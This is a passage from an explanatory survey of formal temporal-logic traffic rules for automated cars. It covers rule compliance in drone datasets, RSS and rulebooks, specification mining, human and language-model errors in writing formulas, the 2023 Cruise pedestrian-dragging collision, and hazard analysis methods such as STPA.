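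The rules assume a clear view of the intersection and leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains and signals from police officers. These are large omissions because cars meet most of these road users at intersections. They were left out because of the work involved, not because the logic can't express them. For example, a rule about cyclists would need its own predicates for where a cyclist is and where the cyclist may go next.

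### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the motorway rules mainly on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They evaluated several seconds of driving from each of more than 2,500 vehicles.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Obey speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than the traffic to the left | 99.2% |
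| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Don't stop | 100% |
| Don't reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.6% |

The perfect scores are little guide to how well people drove, because the recordings contain no situations that would have tested the drivers on those rules. Tailgating and speeding were mostly done by different drivers. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to 65 per cent, and 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2 per cent can have broken more than one.

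It would be natural to suspect that the safe-distance formula is too strict, but its assumptions are generous. It has the same form as the RSS formula, without the acceleration during the response time. It assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s². The minimum gap at 20 metres per second varies enormously between the sets of assumptions in these studies:

| Assumptions | Minimum gap with both cars at 20 m/s |
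|---|---|
| German motorway rule | 7 m |
| RSS, first example above | 56.5 m |
| RSS, 0.5-second response, as in the test on 29 recordings | 55.4 m |
| RSS, 2-second response, otherwise the same | 151 m |

The motorway rule requires a larger gap when the rear car is faster. A car travelling at 35 metres per second behind one at 25 must leave 42 metres. The rule was designed for a machine's reactions, and more than a third of drivers broke it. Allowing a response time of 1 second would raise the minimum gap from 7 metres to 21, so at least as many drivers would break the rule.

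The RSS formulas found violations in a much smaller share of trajectories despite requiring longer gaps, mainly because the two sets of rules define violations differently. Following too closely is itself a violation under the German rule, while the violation under RSS is failing to respond properly. The RSS study also counted monitored trajectories, whereas the motorway study counted vehicles. Neither figure is an estimate of how often people drive dangerously.

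At two intersections in inD, another set of drone recordings, about 90 per cent of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. This overstates compliance, because most never passed a stop sign and so obeyed the rule automatically, which suggests that more than a fifth of those that did pass one broke the rule. Violators typically rolled slowly across the line, or stopped on it or just past it. In a separate test with randomly behaving vehicles in a traffic simulator, about 18 per cent broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

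Because the rules are written in MTL, a driver who stops just past the line gets the same verdict as one who crosses it at full speed. Many of the rules' predicates already compare a measured quantity with a threshold, so part of the work of converting them to STL would be easy.

### Choosing which rule to break

If most human drivers break at least one formal rule within seconds, an automated car that shares the road with them will sometimes be unable to follow every rule. In 2019, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed rulebooks, which deal with this by partially ranking the rules. One rule can rank above another, rank equally with it, or not be comparable with it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

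Suppose a rulebook ranks "don't hit people" above both "don't damage property" and "stay in lane", but doesn't rank the lower two against each other. Crossing the lane marking is then better than hitting a person, but the rulebook gives no way to compare it with scraping a parked van. That accurately reflects the designers' views if they haven't decided, but the car still has to act. Halder and colleagues note that rulebooks can leave several incomparable solutions, and their 2026 planner avoids this by ranking every rule.

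The minimum-violation planner is a last resort. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every formula, and if it fails, another program may try to repair the result. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail, which can happen because other drivers break the rules, the formulas are too strict, or an assumption was wrong. Since its trajectory breaks a rule by design, a human operator or an automated checker should approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

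Sorting violations into bands can reverse the rules' intended order of priority. Halder and colleagues show this with a simple simulated system and eight ranked rules. With five bands per rule, the planner broke the second most important rule more than necessary, which let it keep the third. Across 10,000 random versions of the problem, finer bands reduced such errors substantially. The planner also samples only a limited number of trajectories, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

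### Industry, standards and critics

Mobileye and its owner Intel promoted RSS as a common standard. Weast's *An Open, Transparent, Industry-Driven Approach to AV Safety* presents it as an open, non-proprietary model and invites other companies to use it as a starting point. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a C++ library for RSS and an application of the model to the US road safety regulator's pre-crash scenarios.

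Other companies have taken part in the research. Arechiga worked at the Toyota Research Institute, BMW helped fund the work on German traffic law, and two of the 2026 planner's authors work at the car-parts maker ZF. A researcher at Motional, which develops driverless cars, co-wrote a survey of the field, *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). Their involvement shows commercial interest, but it isn't evidence that cars on the road use these formulas.

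The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users. It doesn't set values for those assumptions, and the choice of values changed the count from 20 violations to 902.

Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis, because its rules don't come from any country's law. A car could follow RSS and still break the law, for example by speeding on an empty road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS was originally a set of equations rather than logical formulas, so nobody could derive the logical consequences of its rules. The paper interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively, and notes that each society decides for itself where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

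Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* that planning for the worst case typically makes automated cars too cautious. They propose learning from traffic data how drivers share responsibility for avoiding each other in different situations. A car that learned this way might fit in better with traffic, but it would be learning from drivers like those on the German motorways, more than a third of whom were too close to a vehicle ahead.

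## Can formulas be learned from recorded behaviour?

The researchers who formalised German motorway law chose the thresholds by hand. Specification mining instead uses a program to find a formula that fits recorded trajectories. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes this as one of the two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification. The other is to write it, either directly or through an easier form such as structured English.

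Mining is most attractive where nobody has written the requirements down. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) report in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that requirements in the car industry can be as vague as "better fuel-efficiency", and that older software normally has none.

### Filling in the blanks

The simplest methods start from a formula with some numbers left blank, such as "always (d ≥ c)", where the program must find c. Formulas with such blanks belong to parametric STL, which Asarin, Donzé, Maler and Ničković introduced in 2011. A blank can stand for a value, such as a distance, or a time, such as a deadline.

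Suppose five cars were recorded passing a pedestrian, at closest distances of 3.1, 2.4, 1.8, 2.9 and 0.9 metres. The rule "always stay at least c metres away" fits all five passes for any c up to 0.9. A limit of 0.1 metres would fit but be uninformative, so mining programs look for a tight value, meaning one that would no longer fit if it were slightly stricter. Here that value is 0.9 metres. It is the distance of the closest pass, so it would be the same if the other four cars had stayed 10 metres away, and the data don't show whether it is safe.

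Five recordings may not include the worst the car can do. Jin and colleagues therefore use a simulator to look for worse cases, in a loop:

1. Find the tightest numbers that fit all the trajectories so far.
2. Search the simulator for an input that makes the system violate the resulting formula.
3. If the search succeeds, add the new trajectory and return to step 1. If it fails, return the formula.

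If the search found a simulated pass at 0.4 metres, the limit would drop to 0.4, and if it found a collision, the limit would drop to 0. The loop loosens the formula after every counterexample, even when the fault is in the car.

Step 1 could take a very long time, because three blanks with 2,000 possible values each have 8 billion combinations. But many templates are monotonic, meaning that moving a number in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. For example, a car that never exceeds 100 miles per hour never exceeds 101 either. A program can therefore use binary search, testing the middle of the range and discarding the half that can't contain the boundary between values that satisfy the formula and values that don't. This takes about 11 tests for 2,000 values, or 33 for three blanks filled one after another.

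Some templates are not monotonic. For example, "The car shifts up between s and s + 5 seconds from now" does not become consistently easier or harder to satisfy as s grows. No algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is monotonic, but an automated solver settled each of four examples in about a tenth of a second.

A template can have several tight answers, and the one the program returns depends on the order in which it fills the blanks. One of Jin and colleagues' templates was "the car can't reach 100 miles per hour within a given time while keeping its engine speed below a given limit". Tightening the time first gave 12.2 seconds, while tightening the engine speed first gave a lower engine-speed limit but a time of 49.9 seconds. In a rule about clearance and speed near pedestrians, the order would determine whether clearance or speed got the stricter limit.

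### What the loop found in car software

Jin and colleagues first tested the loop on a simulated automatic transmission. Their example requirement was that the car never exceed 120 miles per hour or 4,500 engine revolutions per minute. The loop returned the limits that the simulated car did keep, which were 155.5 miles per hour and 4,857 revolutions per minute. These limits are correct, since they match what the car does at full throttle, but a car that reaches them breaks the original requirement.

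A mined number also depends on how thoroughly the program searches. For the template "after shifting into second gear, the car stays there for at least τ seconds", a search from 5 random starting points gave 1.05 seconds. On the same simulated car, 100 starting points gave 0.14 seconds and 1,000 gave 0.06. This template is difficult because gears are whole numbers, so a slight change in the input often leaves the robustness the same and doesn't show which direction to search in.

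The largest test was an industrial prototype of a diesel engine controller, with more than 4,000 blocks in the modelling program Simulink. The loop took eight rounds, 7,000 simulations and 13 hours to find the highest pressure in the engine's air intake. A second template required the pressure to settle near its target after some time τ. The search kept finding counterexamples until τ was almost at the end of the simulation, and the error was still larger than the designers tolerated. The pressure was oscillating, which the designers confirmed was a real bug caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. The loop exposed the bug because the designers already knew that the pressure should settle and could see that the mined formula was unacceptable.

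### Learning the shape of the formula

Templates restrict mining to the kinds of rule that someone has already thought of. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 mining methods from 21 papers, and more than half of the methods also find the formula's structure. Many of these methods need trajectories that people have labelled as good or bad.

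A decision tree sorts trajectories using simple questions, such as "is d always at least 1.5 metres?" At each step the program picks the question and thresholds that best separate good trajectories from bad ones, then repeats this within each group. It then converts the tree into a formula. If passes closer than 1.5 metres are good only when the car stays at or below 2 metres per second, the formula is "(always d ≥ 1.5) or (always v ≤ 2)". Large trees can fit chance patterns in the training data, so some versions of the method prune them.

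An enumerative search program tries formulas from shortest to longest, fills in the numbers in each and stops at the first one with a low enough error rate, so it favours short formulas. To save time, it skips any formula whose robustness scores match those of one it has already tried.

Genetic search keeps a collection of formulas, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. A formula is more likely to survive if it is short and gives good trajectories much higher robustness than bad ones. Bartocci and colleagues note that formulas with "until" are hard to mine and need special methods such as genetic search.

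Neural methods replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, so that a program can adjust a formula gradually, as training adjusts a neural network. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses robustness as a classifier's score, positive for one label and negative for the other.

A classifier built from formulas can be accurate even when trajectories violate formulas they should satisfy. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that give each class of trajectory a pattern of formulas to satisfy or violate, then choose the class whose pattern fits best. Suppose cautious passes should satisfy formula A and violate formula B, and hurried passes should do the reverse. A cautious pass that scores −0.1 on A and −0.5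 on B violates both formulas, but it fits the cautious pattern better, so the program classifies it correctly. Anyone using A as a rule for cautious driving would reject that pass. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how often trajectories satisfy the formulas for their class, separately from accuracy.

### Learning from good behaviour alone

If recordings of normal operation contain no bad examples, a formula that accepts everything fits them perfectly, so the program needs a way to favour stricter formulas. TeLEx, a tool that Jha and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a score that peaks when trajectories satisfy the formula by a small margin. Wang and colleagues use this score to tighten thresholds after training, and point out that tightening a rule around most trajectories can turn others into violations. In the pedestrian example, raising the limit from 0.9 to 1.7 metres fits four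 of the passes more closely but makes the fifth a violation, which is an improvement only if the fifth pass was dangerous.

Anomaly detection relies on the stronger assumption that bad trajectories are rare and look different from the rest. It would probably reject the 0.9-metre pass. But when a dangerous habit is common, as tailgating was in the German motorway recordings, a mined formula might well accept it as normal.

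Demonstrations can contain more information than ordinary recordings, because the demonstrator is trying to do a task well. Shah and colleagues (2018) and Chou and colleagues (2022) both learned linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas from demonstrations. If a program can assume that the demonstrator prefers short routes, a detour is evidence of a rule. A driver who loses 3 seconds by swinging wide of a pedestrian probably had a reason not to pass closer, but a driver on an empty road with no need to hurry may have swung wide by chance. Even a detour that loses time may have another explanation, such as a pothole beside the pedestrian. Demonstrators also make mistakes, and careful ones rarely show what happens when someone breaks the rule.

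### When harmful examples are rare

Serious harm is usually so rare that recordings contain few examples of it. At a rate of one death per million hours of driving, 10,000 hours of recordings would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing a death. A simulator can produce crashes more easily, but most of its runs may still be safe.

In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) looked for formulas that use a car's camera data to predict, 100 simulation steps ahead, whether the car will break a distance rule. In one task, a self-driving car had to stay between 5 and 15 metres from the car it was following. In the other, it had to change lanes without touching traffic cones. Each task had 2,000 simulated runs for training and 400 for testing. About 15 per cent of the runs were unsafe in the first task and 5 per cent in the second.

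| Method | Result of mining | Accuracy (following, cones) | Unsafe runs caught (following, cones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL decision tree | The formula "true" | 83%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| Enumeration | One condition that almost every run meets | 80%, 94% | 3%, 4% |
| Vote among ordinary decision trees | Trees with up to 200 nodes | 83%, 94% | 0%, 4% |
| Nesterini and colleagues' method | Ten formulas, each with at most 7 operators and predicates | 95%, 93% | 77%, 96% |

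The formula "true" accepts every run, and it was 83 per cent accurate on the first task because 83 per cent of the test runs were safe. On the second task it was slightly more accurate than the ten formulas, which rejected nearly all the unsafe runs but also some safe ones. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a safety rule when harm is rare.

The older methods failed because they minimise the share of all runs that they misjudge. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) still describes formula learning in terms of this error rate. Nesterini and colleagues instead add the error rate on safe runs to the error rate on unsafe runs, with a large penalty if either is above 70 per cent. The formula "true" misjudges every unsafe run, so it incurs the penalty. The method then classifies each run by adding up the robustness scores of the ten formulas.

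The improvement required more computing time, with training on the first task taking about 16 hours, compared with less than a second for the STL decision tree. The method worked about as well when 5 per cent of runs were unsafe on the first task and 2.5 per cent on the second. But 2.5 per cent of 2,000 runs is still 50 unsafe examples, and for many serious harms there are no recorded examples.

Short formulas at least let people see what the program has learned. One formula from the first task requires the number of black pixels in the camera image to fall below 38 at some point after step 321 and stay there. This makes sense in a simulation where dark obstacles confuse the car's vision. But a white box adds no black pixels, so this formula alone wouldn't warn about one.

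### Many formulas, one set of labels

Suppose an expert labels the 0.9-metre pass unsafe and the other four safe. Any limit above 0.9 and up to 1.8 metres fits the labels. A program might choose the midpoint, 1.35 metres, although the expert has not labelled a pass at 1.4. If the car in the unsafe pass was also the only one travelling faster than 6 metres per second, "always (v ≤ 6)" fits the labels too. The 1.35-metre rule accepts a car that passes 3 metres away at 10 metres per second and rejects one that passes slowly at 1 metre, while the speed rule does the opposite.

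One way to choose between such rivals is to have a person label more trajectories. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps every formula up to a given size that fits the labels so far, then constructs a trajectory that two of them classify differently for the person to label. Here it could ask about the car that creeps past at 1 metre. Each answer eliminates all the formulas that contradict it.

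Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the program compared all the candidates, it always found the target. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when they could cover any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they were limited to events possible in a simulated environment.

These results come from easier conditions than a real safety rule would present. The formulas were short and written in LTL, so they had no distances or deadlines to learn. A program that already had the right formula and never made a mistake answered the questions in place of a person. Restricting questions to an environment also prevents the learning program from distinguishing formulas that differ only on events outside that environment. If a driving simulator has no ice, for example, the learning program may return a formula that gives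 the wrong verdict on ice.

Roy and Huang also prove that if a formula agrees with the person's labels on all 300 new random trajectories in a final test, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misjudges less than 1 per cent of such trajectories. But if only 0.5 per cent of trajectories are harmful, the formula could misjudge every harmful one and still meet this bound.

Even a perfect learner would reproduce the labeller's judgement. If a second expert also calls the 1.8-metre pass unsafe, the limit moves to somewhere between 1.8 and 2.4 metres. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) defines a positive label as "desired behavior", but a hurried passenger and a pedestrian may desire different things. Either way, the mined formula contains a precise number and no record of the disagreement.

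### Uses that survive

Mining is still useful when nobody relies on the recordings to define safety. It can describe what an undocumented system does, as it did for the diesel engine. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* proposes extracting "de facto" specifications from simulations and having an engineer refine them into requirements. The engineer can also check whether a new version of the software still satisfies the formulas mined from the old one.

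The same approach can describe the behaviour of AI systems. In *SVBRD-LLM* (2025), the language model GPT-5 compared automated and human-driven cars at an intersection in Austin, Texas. It proposed 26 rules about how they differ, and 20 passed verification. Some reflect the automated cars' smoother acceleration. Such rules help identify an automated car, but a car can match all of them and still be unsafe.

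Mining can also find the conditions under which a system follows a human-written rule. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) learns a formula that separates inputs for which the system meets its requirement from those for which it doesn't. Such a formula might show that a car keeps its distance as long as the vehicle ahead never decelerates faster than a certain rate.

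An expert can also write a rule and use data to help set its numbers. The German motorway formula gives a driver 3 seconds to restore a safe gap after another car cuts in. If the 3 were left blank, a mining program could find how long careful drivers take. If most needed 5 seconds, most careful drivers would violate the formula, and the expert could then decide whether to relax it or hold machines to a higher standard.

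Nesterini and colleagues' method is perhaps the most directly useful for safety, because it turns a rule about quantities the car can't measure into formulas about its camera data. People set the limits of 5 and 15 metres before mining began, so the program only had to learn which camera readings tend to come before a violation.

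## Do the formulas say what their authors meant, and is that enough?

Someone has to decide that a formula is the right one, whether a person wrote it or a mining program proposed it. That decision can be wrong because the formula doesn't match the sentence its author had in mind, or because the formula matches perfectly but the sentence leaves out a hazard. Training and software can help with mismatches, but they do little about missing hazards.

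### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL). The project began when two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they surveyed students on a university logic course and a group of researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. These are the shares of wrong answers:

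| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and a mistake in writing does more damage because every later check then uses the wrong rule. Some of the mistakes came from ambiguous English. About 13 per cent of the wrong formulas from the 57 students fit a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on at some point, or that it switches from off to on.

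The most common writing mistake was to leave out an "always". Suppose an engineer formalises the rule about the gas valve as "if gas ≥ 50, then eventually within 10 seconds (valve ≤ 0)". Without an "always", the formula applies only at time zero. If the gas concentration starts at 10 parts per million, the formula is true whatever happens later, and its robustness score is at least 40, so the engineer can't detect the mistake from the score.

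When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 mistook LTL's standard "until" for the weak version, which doesn't require the awaited event to happen.

Reviewing a formula for safety is harder than translating it, because the reviewer must consider every trajectory that satisfies the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a signal temporal logic (STL) formula that constrained the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

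Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so a participant who said that every formula did would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one. In a safety review, the same habit would lead people to approve formulas that permit harm. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. It made no significant difference whether people saw a raw formula, indented English or a decision tree.

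The game was new to all the participants, and an engineer who checks the same kind of vehicle every day might do better. But the formulas had at most 49 symbols and the opposing players never moved, so real reviews could easily be harder. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

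### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

A formula is vacuously satisfied when it is true only because the situation it covers never arises. Let c be a detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a pedestrian is ahead, and let b be the car's braking in metres per second squared. A designer might write "if a pedestrian is detected, brake" as:

*always (if c ≥ 0.5, then eventually within 1 second (b ≥ 3))*

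If mud covers the camera, c stays near 0 and the formula is true even as the car drives into someone. Robustness makes this worse. At each moment, the "if" scores the higher of 0.5 − c and the braking score, so it scores at least 0.1 when the detector is 40 per cent confident and at least 0.5 when the detector sees nothing. A system trained to raise its robustness could therefore score higher by detecting less.

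In a simulator, the designer can replace c with a signal for whether a pedestrian is really there, so that the car violates the rule if it misses someone and doesn't brake. A car on the road has no such signal, so its detector needs a separate test.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a program that finds some of these flaws automatically. They give an example from a survey in which people formalised driving requirements. In one requirement, a car had to exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic wrote:

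*eventually[0,30] (if v > 100, then always[0,20] (v > 100))*

No car can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" condition is false at that moment, so the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the formula is again true. Replacing "if … then" with "and" gives the intended rule.

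The program runs three checks on a formula:

- It tests whether every behaviour satisfies the formula, or none does.
- It tests whether one part of an "and" already follows from the other parts.
- It replaces each predicate in turn with "false" and tests whether the original formula implies the altered one. If so, that predicate makes no difference.

Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the checks on 87 formulas from a study in which 30 people used a graphical tool to formalise ten driving requirements. The three checks found problems in 5, 9 and 5 formulas respectively, 19 in total. The other 68 could still be wrong. For example, one requirement was to keep the speed below 160 for 40 seconds, and "Always[0,40] (v < 100)" would pass all three checks even though it has the wrong limit.

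The program can also detect vacuous passes in test runs. For the braking rule above, it would monitor a second formula, "always (c < 0.5)". If a run satisfies that too, the detector never reported a pedestrian and the run contains no evidence about braking. Some of the perfect scores in the German motorway study were vacuous, such as those for keeping an emergency lane clear in congestion.

### Translation by language models

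Language models can now translate natural language into temporal logic formulas. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite three earlier studies that combine this translation with a check or a repair loop: nl2spec, NL2TL and TR2MTL, which translates traffic rules.

Researchers measure a translator's accuracy against reference formulas. The simplest test is whether the two formulas match exactly as text, but this marks "not eventually not x" wrong when the reference is "always x", which means the same thing. A better test is whether exactly the same trajectories satisfy both formulas. Both tests depend on the reference being right, but even researchers got 28 per cent of their formulas wrong in Greenman and colleagues' survey, and a single law can have several defensible encodings.

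Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the equivalence test for LTL. Their translator uses a small classifier to answer multiple-choice questions about an instruction, such as which place to avoid, if any, instead of generating text. A fixed program then assembles the answers into a formula. On three benchmarks, the translator was at least as accurate as the best language models that run on local hardware. On a set of instructions for a rover in a mine, the most accurate fine-tuned language model made 3.6 times as many errors as the translator.

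Every formula the translator produces is grammatical, but it can still be wrong. If the instruction is to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, and the classifier swaps the two places, the formula sends the robot to the parking lot. The translator is also limited to formulas that its fixed list of questions allows. Schön and colleagues therefore built a second version that chooses the formula's symbols level by level. It can produce nested rules that no fixed list of questions covers, but an early mistake affects every level below it.

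Another approach is to let the translation system withhold a formula. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) add a program that accepts or withholds each formula based on two checks. The first translates the formula back into English, and a language model compares the result with the original sentence. The second translates the sentence several times and counts how many of the formulas are equivalent.

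Each check was weak on its own for STL formulas written by the language model GPT-5.2. Given one wrong formula and one correct formula, repeated translation rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 66 per cent of the time and back-translation about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement between a model's repeated answers is limited evidence that they are correct, because a model that mistranslates a sentence may well make the same mistake every time. Both checks reached about 87 per cent for a fine-tuned model that wrote formulas about spatial relations. Wang and colleagues combine the checks because the two miss different errors.

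They then set the cut-off using sentences with known reference formulas, so that the expected share of all sentences that lead to an accepted wrong formula stays within a chosen limit. Suppose a translator gets 20 per cent of sentences wrong and the limit is 5 per cent. If the checks ranked every wrong formula as more suspicious than every correct one, the program could accept 85 per cent of the formulas. If the checks were no better than chance, it could accept only 25 per cent. A fifth of those would be wrong, which is 5 per cent of all sentences and so within the limit. A user who hears "at most 5 per cent" could easily assume that 95 per cent of the accepted formulas are right, when in this case only 80 per cent would be. The guarantee requires new sentences to resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

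Zeng and colleagues use a language model to draft STL descriptions of dangerous traffic situations for testing automated cars. Their checker rejects a draft if, for example, it lets the car under test react to another car's dangerous manoeuvre before the manoeuvre begins, and the model then repairs the draft. They judge the whole process by the driving it produces, using tests that don't depend on the formula. The descriptions led to at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types they tried.

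Looking at behaviour may also be the best way for a human author to check a formula. A program could generate trajectories that satisfy the formula, and the author could judge whether they are acceptable without knowing any logic. A trajectory in which the car stays parked would reveal the mistake in the formula about exceeding a speed of 100. When the 57 students in Greenman and colleagues' study judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula, 64 of their 513 answers showed signs of a misconception, far below their error rate when writing formulas.

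We still lack direct evidence that example trajectories help people check whether a formula matches what they meant. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example trajectories but didn't test the idea. Roy and Huang's program picks trajectories on which rival formulas give different results, but in their experiments another program, rather than a person, answered the questions. An example can reveal a forgotten hazard only if the hazard appears in it.

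### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, released a reconstruction of the collision by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired (Cruise, 2024). The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

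Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, with her still underneath. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which withdrew the company's permit for commercial driverless service, states that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

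The two formulas that follow are illustrations written for this case, not rules that Cruise used. Let "hit" be 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 otherwise, and let v be the car's speed in metres per second. A designer might require a car to come to rest within 10 seconds of any collision and stay at rest for a minute:

*always (if hit ≥ 1, then eventually[0,10] always[0,60] (v ≤ 0.1))*

The taxi's behaviour satisfies this rule with more than a second to spare, because the rule doesn't restrict what the car does before its final stop. The familiar rule "always (d ≥ 2)" doesn't help either, because the taxi breaks it on impact and scores −2 whether it then stays put or drags someone.

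This rule would have excluded the dragging:

*always (if hit ≥ 1, then eventually[0,2] ((v ≤ 0.1) until (cleared ≥ 1)))*

"Cleared" becomes 1 when a person confirms that nobody is under or touching the car. The "until" must be weak so that the car may wait indefinitely. The taxi stopped within 2 seconds but moved again before anyone had cleared it, so it broke the rule. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* for a similar safeguard, in which remote staff would have had to authorise any further movement. In the actual incident, the staff connected when the taxi was already pulling over.

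Under the rule, a car that had only scraped a bumper would block traffic until someone looked at it. A designer might allow exceptions, but each would depend on the car correctly identifying what it had hit.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that its software made cars stay where they were after some collisions and pull over after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact. Exponent found that the taxi's lidar sensors had little of the pedestrian in view just before the impact. As a result, the software identified a side collision instead of a frontal one and triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to treat that position as unacceptable.

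A rule such as "after a frontal collision with a person, stay put" would therefore have been vacuously satisfied according to the taxi's own data. So would "never move with a person underneath", if the predicate relied on the taxi recognising the person. Its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them. The clearance rule, which requires evidence that the way is clear before the car moves, would have applied because the taxi did detect a collision.

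The software misjudged the impact, and nothing required anyone to check that judgement before the taxi moved. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman points to functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but is inadequate for the situation. He also criticises the goal of the pullover, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Despite its name, this requires only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

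Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. But Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise updated its software and reported that an updated car would have remained stationary. The company had stopped operating by the time NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

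### How hazard analysis looks for missing rules

The checks described above would not have found the flaw in the illustrative stopping rule, because the rule isn't a tautology, the collision triggers it, and it translates its sentence exactly. Engineers look for missing rules through hazard analysis, in which they start from the harm to be prevented and work back to what the system might do.

One widely used method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to people outside the car. They then map who or what controls each part of the system. In this case the driving software controls the motor and brakes, and remote staff can intervene. For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the command "pull over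 after a collision", the analysis might begin like this:

| How the command could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The car stays in a busy lane and another vehicle hits it |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | Someone is under the car |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car moves before remote staff have seen the video |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car keeps going after a wheel meets resistance |

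The second row describes what happened in San Francisco. The analysts would next ask why the software might give the command in that situation. The sensors might not detect anything under the car, or the software might miscalculate the point of impact. Both possibilities count against a rule that relies on the car detecting a person and favour one that requires clearance. The first row shows that staying put is also dangerous, so someone has to decide which risk takes priority.

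Other methods find the same kind of omission in different ways. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could produce it. For example, a car can drag a person only if someone is underneath it and it moves, so a designer can prevent the harm by reliably blocking either event. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies prompts such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part of a design.

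None of these methods can show that a list of hazards is complete, and all of them depend on what the analysts are willing to consider. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a collision. The exact sequence was unusual, but an analyst can cover the hazard by asking what the car should do if someone is underneath it, however they got there, without having to foresee a second vehicle throwing a pedestrian into the car's path.

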